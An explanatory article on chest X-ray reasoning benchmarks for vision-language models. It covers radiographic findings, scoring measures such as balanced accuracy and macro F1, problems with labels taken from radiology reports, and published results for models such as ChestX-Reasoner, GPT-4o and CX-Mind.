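# Testing vision-language models on chest X-ray reasoning: diagnosis, anomaly detection and temporal comparison

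## Chest radiographs, vision-language models and the four kinds of task

A chest X-ray reasoning benchmark is a set of chest radiographs with questions and reference answers, which the benchmark's makers count as correct. Researchers use it to test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. Some questions are about one disease, some require a list of everything abnormal on the film, and some are about changes since an earlier film of the same patient. A few benchmarks also grade the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. RadRBench-CXR, which Fan, Liang and colleagues introduced in *ChestX-Reasoner* (2025), includes all three kinds of question and grades the reasoning.

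### What a chest film shows

A chest radiograph records how much of an X-ray beam passes through the chest to a detector on the far side. Bone and fluid absorb more X-rays than air does, so they appear white and air-filled lung appears dark. Each pixel combines the absorption of everything along a ray's path, which is the main reason radiographs are hard to read. Jones, Buchlak and colleagues (2021), in *Chest radiographs and machine learning*, write that the ribs and the mediastinum (the heart, great vessels and other tissue between the lungs) obscure up to 40% of the lung. *A review on lung boundary detection in chest X-rays* (2019) gives a lower figure of 15% for the lung obscured by the heart, vessels and diaphragm on a frontal view, but this excludes the ribs. Radiologists add a lateral view, taken from the side, when they need to see behind these structures.

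For the standard frontal film, called posteroanterior (PA), the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters from the back. Patients too ill to stand usually get an anteroposterior (AP) film, often lying in bed, with the beam entering from the front. Several findings look different depending on the patient's position. A shallow breath, a large body or overlying tubes and wires can also hide a faint shadow.

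Some disease is not visible on a chest radiograph, so even a perfect reader would miss it. *Imaging in patients with acute dyspnea* (Milos, Bartha and colleagues, 2023) cites a multicentre study of emergency patients that used computed tomography (CT) as the standard. Radiographs detected only 43.5% of the lung opacities that CT showed, and CT confirmed only 27% of the opacities that readers had reported on the radiographs. In another cited study, of elderly patients with suspected pneumonia, radiographs missed just 9.4% of cases. These results differ so much that no single figure for the accuracy of chest X-rays means much.

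Radiologists call an abnormality or sign visible on the film a *finding*. Six findings appear repeatedly in the benchmarks. Most of the definitions here follow Bankier (2024), *Fleischner Society glossary of terms for thoracic imaging*.

Two of them occupy the pleural space, the thin gap between the two membranes that separate lung from chest wall. A *pleural effusion* is excess fluid there. On an upright film, a small effusion blunts the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and a larger one forms a uniform white area at the bottom of the chest. When the patient lies flat, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and appears only as a grey haze. According to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* (2009), up to a litre can collect without blunting the angle. A *pneumothorax* is air in the same space. On an upright film, the edge of the lung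 appears as a thin curved line with no vessels beyond it, but this line may be missing when the patient is lying down.

*Pulmonary edema*, *consolidation* and *atelectasis* all whiten the lung itself. Edema is fluid in the lung's connective tissue or air sacs, often because the heart is pumping poorly. Its signs include thin lines at the edges of the lung, thickened-looking bronchial walls and, in some patients, whiteness spreading from the centre in the shape of a bat's wings. Interstitial edema, the kind in the connective tissue, can show on a film before the patient has symptoms, according to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part II)* (2009). In consolidation, fluid or other material replaces the air in the air sacs. The term doesn't specify the cause, since the material may be pus, as in pneumonia, or something else, such as blood. Atelectasis is partial or complete collapse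 of a lung or part of one. The collapsed part takes up less room, so neighbouring structures shift towards it. Atelectasis can also be mistaken for an effusion, and Milos and colleagues report that it accounts for most false-positive findings of effusion on bedside films.

*Cardiomegaly* is an enlarged heart. The usual test is the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest. The upper limit of normal is 50%. *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* (2024) states that the ratio is most accurate on a PA film. On an AP film the heart is farther from the detector, so its shadow is larger and the ratio is higher, even though the heart is the same size.

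### From findings to impression

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* recommends that a radiologist's report have a *findings* section, which describes what is on the images, followed by an *impression*, which gives a diagnosis or a short list of possible ones. The report should also give the relevant clinical information, answer any specific question from the referring doctor and compare the new images with earlier studies if there are any.

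In this invented example, a 72-year-old woman has swollen ankles and four days of worsening breathlessness. Her doctor wants to know whether she has heart failure or pneumonia. She has an upright PA film from today and another taken the same way four days ago. In the findings, the radiologist writes that the heart measures 58% of the chest width, that fine lines mark the edges of both lungs, that fluid blunts both costophrenic angles and has increased since the prior film, and that there is no consolidation or pneumothorax. The radiologist's impression is pulmonary edema with enlarging effusions, probably from heart failure. The judgment that heart failure is the probable cause rests partly on her swollen ankles, which the films don't show.

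Context of this kind helps. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) notes that a clear clinical question lets the radiologist offer a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list. Context can also mislead, so Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, advise radiologists to look at the images before reading the history and old reports. They draw on a study by Kim and Mansfield, who classified 1,269 errors in 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses. In 42% of the errors, the abnormality was visible but the radiologist missed it. Another 22% were failures of "satisfaction of search", where the reader finds one abnormality and overlooks a more important one. Faulty reasoning about a finding the radiologist had noticed made up 9%. Failure to consult earlier studies accounted for 5% and too much trust in an earlier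 report for 6%, according to *Natural Language Processing and Graph Theory* (2022), which cites the same study. The examinations covered many kinds of imaging, so these percentages may not hold for chest films alone. Still, most of the errors were failures to see an abnormality, which matters when interpreting results from a benchmark named for "reasoning".

### How a VLM produces an answer

Current systems typically join an image encoder to a large language model, as Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*. One common encoder, the Vision Transformer, cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can process. The language model receives the image tokens together with the tokens of the question and generates its output one token at a time. If X is the image, Q the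 question and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the output, the model computes at each step a probability

P(yₜ | X, Q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

for every possible next token, and the system picks one. All three inputs count: the image, the question and whatever the model has already written. But nothing in the formula fixes how much the image counts. A model can produce a fluent and even a correct answer from the wording of the question and a knowledge of which diseases are common.

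A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes before its final answer. Fan and colleagues trained their model to put the trace and the answer in separate pairs of tags, so that a program can extract and grade each one. When given a different instruction, the same model answers without a trace. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the trace can influence the answer, but a sensible trace does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

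Traces also mix general statements that are true of any film with statements that require looking at the one in question. When asked whether a film showed cardiomegaly, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o correctly explained the cardiothoracic ratio and its 50% threshold. It then wrote that this heart was within the limit and answered no, but the reference answer was yes.

### One patient, four kinds of task

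Every kind of question in RadRBench-CXR can be asked about the invented patient's films. Fan and colleagues count five task types because they treat choosing among single diseases and choosing among combinations of diseases as separate tasks.

| Task | Films | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | Today's | Does this chest X-ray show a pleural effusion? | Yes |
| Choice: single diseases | Today's | Which finding is present? A) pneumothorax B) pleural effusion C) fracture D) consolidation | B |
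| Choice: combinations | Today's | Which findings are present? A) cardiomegaly, edema, pleural effusion B) pneumothorax, fracture, lung lesion C) consolidation, atelectasis, pleural effusion D) cardiomegaly, pneumothorax, consolidation | A |
| Anomaly detection | Today's | Which findings are in this chest X-ray? | Cardiomegaly, edema, pleural effusion |
| Temporal comparison | Today's and the prior film | Has the pleural effusion improved, stayed stable or worsened? | Worsened |

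The first three rows are closed questions, meaning that the options are fixed. A closed question names the finding to look for, which is a large hint, and random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and a quarter of those with four options. Questions about combinations of diseases offer more ways to reach the right answer than questions about single diseases, although they look harder. In the example, edema appears only in option A, so a model that recognises edema can choose correctly without considering the heart. A model that can only rule out pneumothorax and consolidation will also choose A.

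Anomaly detection here means listing all abnormal findings without being given options, which removes these hints. It is closer to what the radiologist did for the findings section, and it shows when a reader stops after the first finding. Scoring is harder, because a program must decide whether "fluid at both bases" matches "pleural effusion" and how much to deduct for an extra item.

Temporal comparison requires a model to judge each film and also the difference between them. The invented patient was standing for both films. If she had been lying down for the first one, four days earlier, the fluid would have looked different even if its volume hadn't changed, and the model would have had to allow for the change in position.

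None of the questions in the table mentions the ankles or the breathlessness, and neither do the sample questions that Fan and colleagues print. Those samples also use the word "disease" loosely, since the options include lung opacity, which is a description, and support devices, which are deliberately placed tubes and lines.

### Counting right answers

Closed questions are easy to score, but the choice of measure can change how well a model appears to perform. Suppose a model is asked whether each of 200 films shows an effusion, and 40 of them do.

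| | Effusion present | Effusion absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Model answers no | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct, here (30 + 136) / 200, or 83%. *Sensitivity* is the share of films with the finding that the model labels as positive, 30 / 40, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of films without the finding that the model labels as negative, 136 / 160, or 85%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 80%.

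An accuracy of 83% is only three percentage points above the *constant-answer baseline*, the score a program would get by giving the same answer to every question. A program that always answers no gets 160 of the 200 films right, or 80%, but never finds an effusion. Its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A program that always answers yes has an accuracy of 20% and also a balanced accuracy of 50%. A constant answer can also score well when there are three options. If 60% of the effusions in a set of film pairs are stable, a program that always answers "stable" has an accuracy of 60%.

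Each of these percentages comes from a sample, and another 200 films would give somewhat different ones. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With the usual approximation, the interval for the accuracy above runs from 78% to 88%, which includes the 80% scored by the program that always answers no. The interval for balanced accuracy runs from about 73% to 87%, far above the 50% that any constant answer would score. So the model does distinguish films with effusions from films without them, which accuracy alone would have left in doubt. The interval for sensitivity is wider, from 62% to 88%, because sensitivity is calculated from only 40 films. Small test sets also produce wide intervals in published work. Fan and colleagues report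 intervals for their own model's accuracy that are under five percentage points wide for yes-or-no diagnosis and 24 points wide for temporal comparison.

The choice of denominator also explains much of an apparent contradiction between published figures for human readers. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024) cites disagreement rates of 1–3% among radiologists, from studies with a mixture of normal and abnormal cases like that of daily practice. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* (2021) reports that radiology residents in an emergency department potentially missed some 20–30% of effusions, pneumonias and pneumothoraces. The 1–3% is a share of all films, including the normal ones on which readers seldom differ, whereas the residents' rates cover only films on which at least one board-certified radiologist had seen the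 finding. The residents were also less experienced. Because one board-certified radiologist's opinion was enough for a finding to count as present, some of the "misses" may have been false alarms by that radiologist.

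## How questions and reference answers are made

A score such as sensitivity depends on who decided that the finding was present. In RadRBench-CXR, that decision often traces back to a single radiologist who wrote a report to answer a doctor's question. To build the benchmark, Fan and colleagues took question formats from an earlier one, gathered X-rays from five public datasets, evened out the mix of diseases and had GPT-4o convert reports into reasoning.

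### Question formats from CheXbench

*A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, CheXbench, and a VLM, CheXagent. RadRBench-CXR reuses four of CheXbench's question formats.

| Format in CheXbench | Options | Questions | Films from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | Yes, no | 433 | CheXpert, RSNA, SIIM |
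| Single disease | Four findings | 864 | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, OpenI |
| Several diseases | Four sets of findings | 1,387 | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, OpenI |
| Temporal comparison | Improved, stable, worsened | 62 | MS-CXR-T |

The reference answers to these questions come from different sources, even within one row. Expert radiologists labelled the CheXpert test films. For OpenI, Chen and colleagues used codes from the Medical Subject Headings, a standard vocabulary for indexing medical literature. The MIMIC-CXR labels come from reports. On single-disease questions, CheXagent scored 71% on OpenI, 69% on CheXpert and 57% on MIMIC-CXR. The films and the lists of possible findings also differ between the datasets, so these scores don't show how much of the gap is due to the labels.

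CheXbench has no questions that require a list of all abnormalities. Its closest task is writing the findings section of a report. Anomaly detection is therefore the only task type in RadRBench-CXR without a direct precedent in CheXbench.

### The films and the mix of diseases

MIMIC-CXR contains films and reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. CheXpert, from Stanford, has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, according to *A foundation model for generalizable disease diagnosis in chest X-ray images* (2024). MS-CXR-T consists of pairs of films of the same patient, with labels for how a finding changed between them. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) supplied a pneumonia dataset, and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) supplied a pneumothorax dataset. Neither dataset includes reports, so Fan and colleagues could use them for questions and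 answers but not for reasoning.

Some findings are far more common than others on hospital X-rays, so Fan and colleagues balanced the questions to make the most common disease appear at most twice as often as the rarest. A model that answers 90% of effusion questions but only 50% of fracture questions correctly would score 88% on a test with 10,000 effusion questions and 500 fracture questions. With only twice as many effusion questions as fracture questions, it would score 77%. Balancing makes poor performance on rare findings easier to see, but the score no longer estimates how often the model would be right in a hospital, where common findings dominate.

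### From a report to a chain of reasoning

For the questions with reasoning, GPT-4o worked in three stages. If the question was whether today's film of the invented 72-year-old patient shows cardiomegaly, GPT-4o would first draft a plan, such as comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest and checking the ratio against the threshold. It would then look in the report for evidence and find that the heart measures 58% of the chest width. Finally, it would combine the plan and evidence into a chain of reasoning, concluding that the heart is enlarged because 58% is above the 50% limit.

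A radiologist's report contains observations and conclusions, but not the order in which the radiologist looked at things or the possibilities they rejected. Although the result reads like a radiologist thinking aloud, GPT-4o supplied the order and the rejected possibilities.

Fan and colleagues then scored each chain for factuality, meaning how far its content agrees with the report, and removed every chain that scored below the maximum of 1. This filter can catch statements that GPT-4o made up, but not errors in the report itself, because a chain that repeats such an error still agrees with the report. The filter may also favour easy cases, since a chain is more likely to pass when the report states everything the plan requires.

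Radiologists who reviewed the material gave it average ratings of 7.83, 7.25 and 7.97 on a scale from −10 to 10, equivalent to 8.9, 8.6 and 9.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. Individual ratings can vary widely around such averages. In a study by Chen and colleagues, residents used the same range to judge whether CheXagent's draft reports addressed the reason for the examination, and their ratings had a mean of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 5.96.

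The finished collection is much larger for training than for testing.

| | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.2 million | 7,300 |
| Answer and reasoning | 59,000 | About 1,000 |

The 59,000 questions that Fan and colleagues cite in their abstract are training questions, with 301,000 reasoning steps, or about five per question. Any published reasoning score is based on the test set, which has about 1,000 questions, or only about 200 for each of the five task types if divided evenly. Training and test questions come from the same datasets, so a model trained on the 59,000 learns how radiologists at those hospitals write, as well as what disease looks like. Both help when the test compares its reasoning with reports from the same hospitals.

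### How labels from reports go wrong

Radiologists can't label hundreds of thousands of films by hand, so researchers use software to turn reports into labels. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC-CXR, also offers a version with such labels, MIMIC-CXR-JPG. The labels mark each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or unmentioned. For example, "a large pleural effusion" makes effusion positive, and "no pleural effusion" makes it negative. According to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025), older software needed custom training for each use, whereas a large language model can extract labels with a suitable prompt.

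Radiologists who agree about a film can still word their reports differently, which makes it hard for software to give those reports the same labels. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) catalogued these differences in *Reporting Practice Matters*. For example, one radiologist writes "cardiomegaly" and another "enlarged cardiac silhouette". One writes that there is no effusion and another that the pleura look normal, which means the same but doesn't name the finding.

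Hedged wording is harder to turn into a reference answer. A radiologist may write that a shadow is "consistent with" edema, "likely represents" edema or is "worrisome for" something else. A yes-or-no question has no option for "possibly", so the benchmark's builders must count the hedged finding as present, count it as absent or leave the film out. Leaving it out removes the films on which a careful reader was unsure, which makes the test easier than reading films in practice.

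Jeong and colleagues also measured how much the style of a reference report affects models' scores. They had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite reports in different styles while keeping the clinical content. Radiologists compared 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, and in 98.8% of them they found no difference that would affect treatment. The team then graded nine report-writing models against both versions. When the models were scored on MIMIC-CXR with the RadCliQ-v1 metric, shortening the description of normal findings in the reference reports moved CheXOne from third place to first and Libra from first to second, although the models' outputs had not changed. The experiment tested whole reports, not closed questions, but a benchmark that grades reasoning against a report is open to the same effect.

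Even a perfectly extracted label usually reflects one reader's opinion. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) compared an AI system with radiologists' reports on films from primary care in Oulu, Finland. After the researchers set aside 46 text-labelling errors, 156 films remained on which the radiologist had reported a finding and the AI system had not. In a consensus reading, the findings on 147 of these were judged insignificant, over-diagnosed or otherwise unremarkable. The system therefore had 156 misses when measured against the reports, but only nine when measured against the consensus. The reports weren't necessarily wrong, since some of the 147 findings may have been visible but harmless. A benchmark that records only whether a finding is present can't show whether it is clinically significant.

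A label can also be correct because of evidence that isn't on the film, such as the invented patient's swollen ankles. If a benchmark asked whether she had heart failure, a model given only the film would have to guess without knowing about her ankles, as the radiologist did. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, add that radiologists typically use several views, while their own experiments, like many others, gave the model a single frontal film. If the radiologist saw an effusion only in a side view, the label would still mark it as present.

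Prior films cause a similar problem. Researchers have tried to solve it by removing references to earlier reports. One such collection, CXR-PRO, is listed on PhysioNet and contains 374,139 edited reports from MIMIC-CXR. Editing removes phrases like "increased since the prior film", but it can't remove the prior film's influence on the radiologist. A radiologist who knows that the base of the lung was clear four days ago may confidently call a faint haze an effusion, when they might have hesitated if they had seen only today's film.

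### When the report doesn't mention a finding

No report mentions every possible finding, so a benchmark that needs a yes or no answer for unmentioned findings must have a rule for them. The simplest rule is to count them as absent. Radiologists' habits give this rule some support. *CLEAR* (2025), a method for evaluating radiology reports, notes that "unmentioned" overlapped heavily with "negative" because radiologists often don't state that something is normal. But radiologists also leave out findings that are present. In intensive care, for example, a doctor may order a film only to check the position of a tube, and the radiologist may not mention a mildly enlarged heart.

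Kobayashi and colleagues tested the rule on CheXpert. Two board-certified radiologists checked films for three findings, and a finding counted as present if either one marked it as definitely or probably there. The team then looked at whether the original reports mentioned it.

| Finding | Films with the finding whose report omitted it | Films with no mention that showed the finding |
|---|---|---|
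| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The right-hand column matters more for a benchmark than the middle one, because it gives the share of "no" answers that would be wrong if the benchmark treated every unmentioned finding as absent. That share is highest for effusion, even though radiologists omitted it least often of the three. Effusions were much more common on these films, so a larger share of the reports that didn't mention one described films that showed one.

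These rates are probably too high, since a finding counted as present if even one radiologist rated it "probably" present. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 19.8% rate runs from about 11% to 28%. Still, any error rate in that range would affect scores. Suppose half of a benchmark's effusion questions have the reference answer "yes", which is always correct, and the other half have "no" because the report didn't mention an effusion. If 20% of the "no" answers are wrong, a perfect reader scores 90%. A model that had learned which effusions radiologists tend to leave out of reports could score higher than the perfect reader.

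Models do learn such omissions in training. In another experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues deleted the mention of an effusion or an enlarged heart from 10%, 20% or 30% of the reports that had one, then trained models on the results. When training treated unmentioned findings as absent, the models missed more findings as the deletions increased. When training treated them as unknown, sensitivity stayed at 76–77% even with the most deletions. A benchmark with answers from equally incomplete reports might not show this difference, because it would score some of the models' omissions as correct.

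Language models that grade text are also inconsistent in how they treat unmentioned findings. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had one model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a film. Other models then judged sentences from radiology reports using only the checklist. Some sentences, such as "no pleural effusion", agreed with the film's label but denied a finding that the checklist didn't mention. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of these sentences, while Phi-4-mini accepted 97%.

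Vosoughi and colleagues then entered every unmentioned finding as absent. All the checking models except Gemma-3-4B now accepted at least 97% of the denials that agreed with the labels, but they also accepted about 90% or more of the denials that contradicted them. The rule made the models agree with one another, but they were still not good at telling true denials from false ones. It also changed the checklist model's apparent gain from training, which rose from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points when measured with one checking model and fell from 7.0 to 3.1 with another, although the checklist model's readings of the films were the same.

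### Other sources of reference answers

Some newer benchmarks use a language model instead of templates to write questions from reports. The questions are more varied, but they still depend on what the report includes and leaves out. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 10.8% of a first sample of 120 questions written by GPT-4o had more than one valid answer. Most of these were about absent findings. After revisions, they found only two errors in 300 questions.

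Software can also derive reference answers by measuring the X-ray image. In CXReasonBench, a program outlines the organs and computes quantities such as the cardiothoracic ratio, so the answer doesn't depend on a radiologist's wording or knowledge of the patient. But this works only for findings with a geometric definition, and if the program misplaces the edge of the heart, the reference answer is wrong.

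The remaining option is for radiologists to reread the films for the benchmark. It is the most expensive, and the most thoroughly documented recent attempt ended with only 200 films.

### The RSNA workgroup's benchmark

*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, January 2026) presents REVEAL-CXR, built by an RSNA group that develops tests for language models. The group started with 13,735 chest X-ray studies and reports that had never been public. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from the reports, and a smaller model, Phi-4-Reasoning, matched them to 12 labels, including pleural effusion, cardiomegaly, lung nodule and airspace opacity. The group then sampled 1,000 of the studies, 700 of which had two or more suggested labels.

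Seventeen chest radiologists from 10 institutions in four countries checked the labels. Three of them reviewed each study independently. They saw the film and the suggested labels but not the report, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". For 619 of the 1,000 studies, the majority did not choose "Agree All".

This result is a strong reason for caution about labels taken from reports, but it doesn't mean that 62% of the labels were wrong. Radiologists were told to choose "Agree Mostly" when the labels were plausible but a finding was subtle or open to interpretation. Wei and colleagues later merged this option with "Disagree" because the radiologists hadn't used the two consistently. One doubtful label was also enough to prevent full acceptance of a set. If each of three labels independently had an 80% chance of full acceptance, a radiologist would fully accept all three only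 51% of the time. Two language models also processed the reports to produce the labels, so some of the errors may come from the models rather than the reporting radiologist.

The experts didn't always agree among themselves either. Wei and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 85% of films and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. κ was 0.622 for the decision whether to accept a set of labels in full. For individual findings, it ranged from 0.484 for airspace opacity, a general term for whitened lung, to 0.809 for hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. These values somewhat overstate agreement, because each radiologist was compared with a majority vote that included their own. Even so, a reference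 answer about airspace opacity is less reliable than one about a hernia.

Only the 381 studies with at least two "Agree All" votes could enter the benchmark. The team kept all 123 that had one of the less common findings, added the 77 others with the most labels, and randomly split these 200 into 100 public studies and 100 that RSNA keeps for its own evaluations. Developers can't train on the reserved films or tune a model to them, which is an advantage over RadRBench-CXR, whose sources are public.

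The selection makes the test harder by favouring rare findings and patients with several diseases, but easier by excluding films on which the experts couldn't endorse the labels, which presumably include many of the most ambiguous ones. Every remaining film has between one and four of the 12 findings, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm on a normal film. The benchmark is also small. If a model gets 80 of the 100 reserved films right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 72% to 88%. Some findings, such as hiatal hernia, appear on fewer than ten films.

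RSNA Benchmarks' *Publications* (2026), the project's own web page, reports "at least three independent confirmations" for each study. Wei and colleagues describe a weaker rule, under which two full agreements out of three reviews were enough. But the dataset records whether two or all three radiologists agreed, so researchers can score the unanimous films separately. Maggie Chung, one of the benchmark's creators, argued in RSNA's webinar *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026) that reference standards should preserve uncertainty.

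The radiologists also saw the suggested labels from the start, whereas for earlier RSNA datasets they had labelled films from scratch. Wei and colleagues expected the suggestions to save time and reduce omissions. Suggestions can also sway a radiologist's judgement, especially when a shadow is faint and the suggested label already names it. No group labelled the same films without suggestions, so the size of that effect is unknown.

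## Diagnosis questions: one disease, or several at once

The simplest way to test a model on an X-ray with a reference answer is to give it fixed options and check which one it picks. RadRBench-CXR tests diagnosis this way with three kinds of question: yes or no, a choice of four single diseases, and a choice of four combinations of diseases. For the combinations, Fan and colleagues count the most clinically relevant option as correct.

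### From written answer to score

A VLM writes text, so a program has to extract the answer before scoring it. During training, Fan and colleagues' program takes the text between the model's answer tags and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the correct option and 0 if not. For the benchmark scores, they also check directly whether the answer matches the label. There is no partial credit, so if a film shows cardiomegaly, edema and an effusion, a model that picks an option with two of the three scores the same as one that picks pneumothorax and fracture.

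Matching a model's answer to one of the options takes some care, because one model may write "B", another "B) pleural effusion" and a third a sentence about fluid at the lung base. On ReXVQA, their benchmark with four options per question, Pal and colleagues report that LLaVA, an open general-purpose model, failed to give a valid answer in the required form on 2.37% of questions, and the other seven models on at most 0.05%. Larger failure rates can distort a comparison. Suppose a model gives unusable text for 10% of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly. It scores 72% if the failures count as wrong and 80% if the researchers leave them out. The lower score reflects what a user would experience, while the higher one is closer to how well the model reads films.

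Because guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions but only 25% in either four-option format, accuracies in different formats aren't directly comparable. One remedy is to rescale them:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Random guessing then scores 0% and a perfect set of answers scores 100%, regardless of the number of options. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa.

### The RadRBench-CXR scores of 2025

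Fan and colleagues compared their own model, ChestX-Reasoner, with eight others. GPT-4o was the best of the general-purpose models on diagnosis. The rescaled figures below are calculated from the models' accuracies and the chance levels above.

| Format | Chance | ChestX-Reasoner (95% interval) | Rescaled | GPT-4o | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 80.0% (77.6–82.1%) | 60% | 62.0% | 24% |
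| Four single diseases | 25% | 68.8% (64.1–73.2%) | 58% | 49.8% | 33% |
| Four combinations | 25% | 78.5% (73.5–83.1%) | 71% | 49.2% | 32% |

GPT-4o is most accurate on yes-or-no questions, but that is also where it improves on random guessing the least. ChestX-Reasoner's scores of 80.0% and 68.8% are almost the same once rescaled to account for guessing, which suggests a similar level of skill.

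These scores are now out of date, since much stronger general models have followed GPT-4o. The comparison was also uneven from the start, because ChestX-Reasoner had trained on questions built in the same way as the test and GPT-4o had not. CheXagent did about as well as ChestX-Reasoner on all three formats, even though its reasoning scores were near zero. The lead over GPT-4o is therefore stronger evidence that specialised training helped at the time than that reasoning did.

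### Why combinations may be easier

ChestX-Reasoner scored 9.7 percentage points higher on combinations of diseases than on single diseases. The two confidence intervals are close but don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that the model could eliminate wrong options, as in the earlier example question, where recognising edema alone was enough to find the answer.

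A model can score higher on questions with several diseases than on single-disease questions without being any better at reading films. Suppose it recognises any given finding 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. On a single-disease question, it scores 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 70%. Now suppose the correct combination has two findings that appear in no other option, so recognising either is enough. If the misses are independent, the model misses both 16% of the time, so it scores 84% plus a quarter of 16%, or 88%.

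This remains a hypothesis, and GPT-4o's results fit it badly. The same calculation, based on GPT-4o's accuracy on single diseases, predicts about 66% on combinations, but GPT-4o scored 49.2%. The wrong options may share findings with the right one, which would make them harder to eliminate. In the example question about the invented 72-year-old patient, effusion and cardiomegaly each appear in two of the four options. GPT-4o may also be more likely to overlook a finding on a film when it has overlooked another.

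ChestX-Reasoner's gap could have other explanations. The model may have learned in training which diseases tend to occur together, and could then reject unlikely combinations without using the film. Patients with several diseases may also be sicker and have more obvious findings. We can't tell from the published accuracies how much each explanation contributes. A direct test would keep the film and the correct answer the same and change only the wrong options, from ones that share no finding with the correct answer to ones that differ from it by a single finding. If elimination explains the gap, accuracy should fall as the options become more alike.

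### Labelling every finding separately

A benchmark can require a yes or no for every finding on a list instead of offering combinations to choose from. With 12 findings, there are 4,096 possible answers instead of four, and the model can't use wrong options to work out the right one. But the researchers must decide how to score an answer that is partly right.

In this invented example, a model judges five films for four findings. Film 1 is the 72-year-old patient's.

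| Film | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiomegaly, edema, effusion | Cardiomegaly, effusion |
| 2 | Effusion | Effusion |
| 3 | None of the four | Effusion |
| 4 | Cardiomegaly, effusion | Cardiomegaly, effusion |
| 5 | Pneumothorax | None of the four |

*Exact match* gives credit only when the whole set of findings is right. The model achieves this on films 2 and 4, so it scores 40%. *Per-finding accuracy* treats each finding on each film as a separate decision. Three of the 20 decisions are wrong (the missed edema, the missed pneumothorax and the false effusion), so the model scores 85%.

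*Macro F1* starts with a score for each finding:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of films on which the model correctly reports the finding, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. The formula doesn't include correct "no" answers. The model's F1 is 1 for cardiomegaly, 6/7 (0.86) for effusion, and 0 for both edema and pneumothorax. Macro F1 is the mean of these four scores, 0.46.

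The same answers therefore score 40% on exact match, 85% on per-finding accuracy and 0.46 on macro F1. A program that reports nothing on any film scores 20%, 65% and 0. Per-finding accuracy is generous because most findings are absent from most films. Exact match is harsh, giving no credit for film 1 even though the model named two of its three findings. Macro F1 reflects the model's failure to detect edema or pneumothorax, because it weights rare and common findings equally. That weighting also makes it unstable, since recognising the one pneumothorax would have raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.71.

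The model missed the edema on film 1, but it would still have answered a multiple-choice question about the film correctly, because it recognises cardiomegaly and effusion and only one option in the earlier example contains both. A model can therefore score highly on combinations of diseases without ever detecting one of the diseases involved.

### CX-Mind on the same formats

*CX-Mind* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a later model of the same name on yes-or-no, single-disease and combination questions. The researchers built their own test from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 2,000 randomly chosen samples per task category, and added 500 per category from OpenI, which they had reserved for testing on unfamiliar films. On multiple-choice questions, the model outputs an assessment of each option in turn before its final answer.

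On yes-or-no questions, CX-Mind scored 82% and 78% on the two familiar sources, while ChestX-Reasoner scored 67% and 72%. CX-Mind led ChestX-Reasoner by an average of 21 percentage points on single diseases and 21.2 on combinations. It led CheXagent by 19.5 points on single diseases and 63.5 on combinations. On yes-or-no questions about the OpenI films, it scored 12.2 points higher than GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also tested CX-Mind on a hospital's own films, and this report covers that test later, as it bears on clinical reliability.

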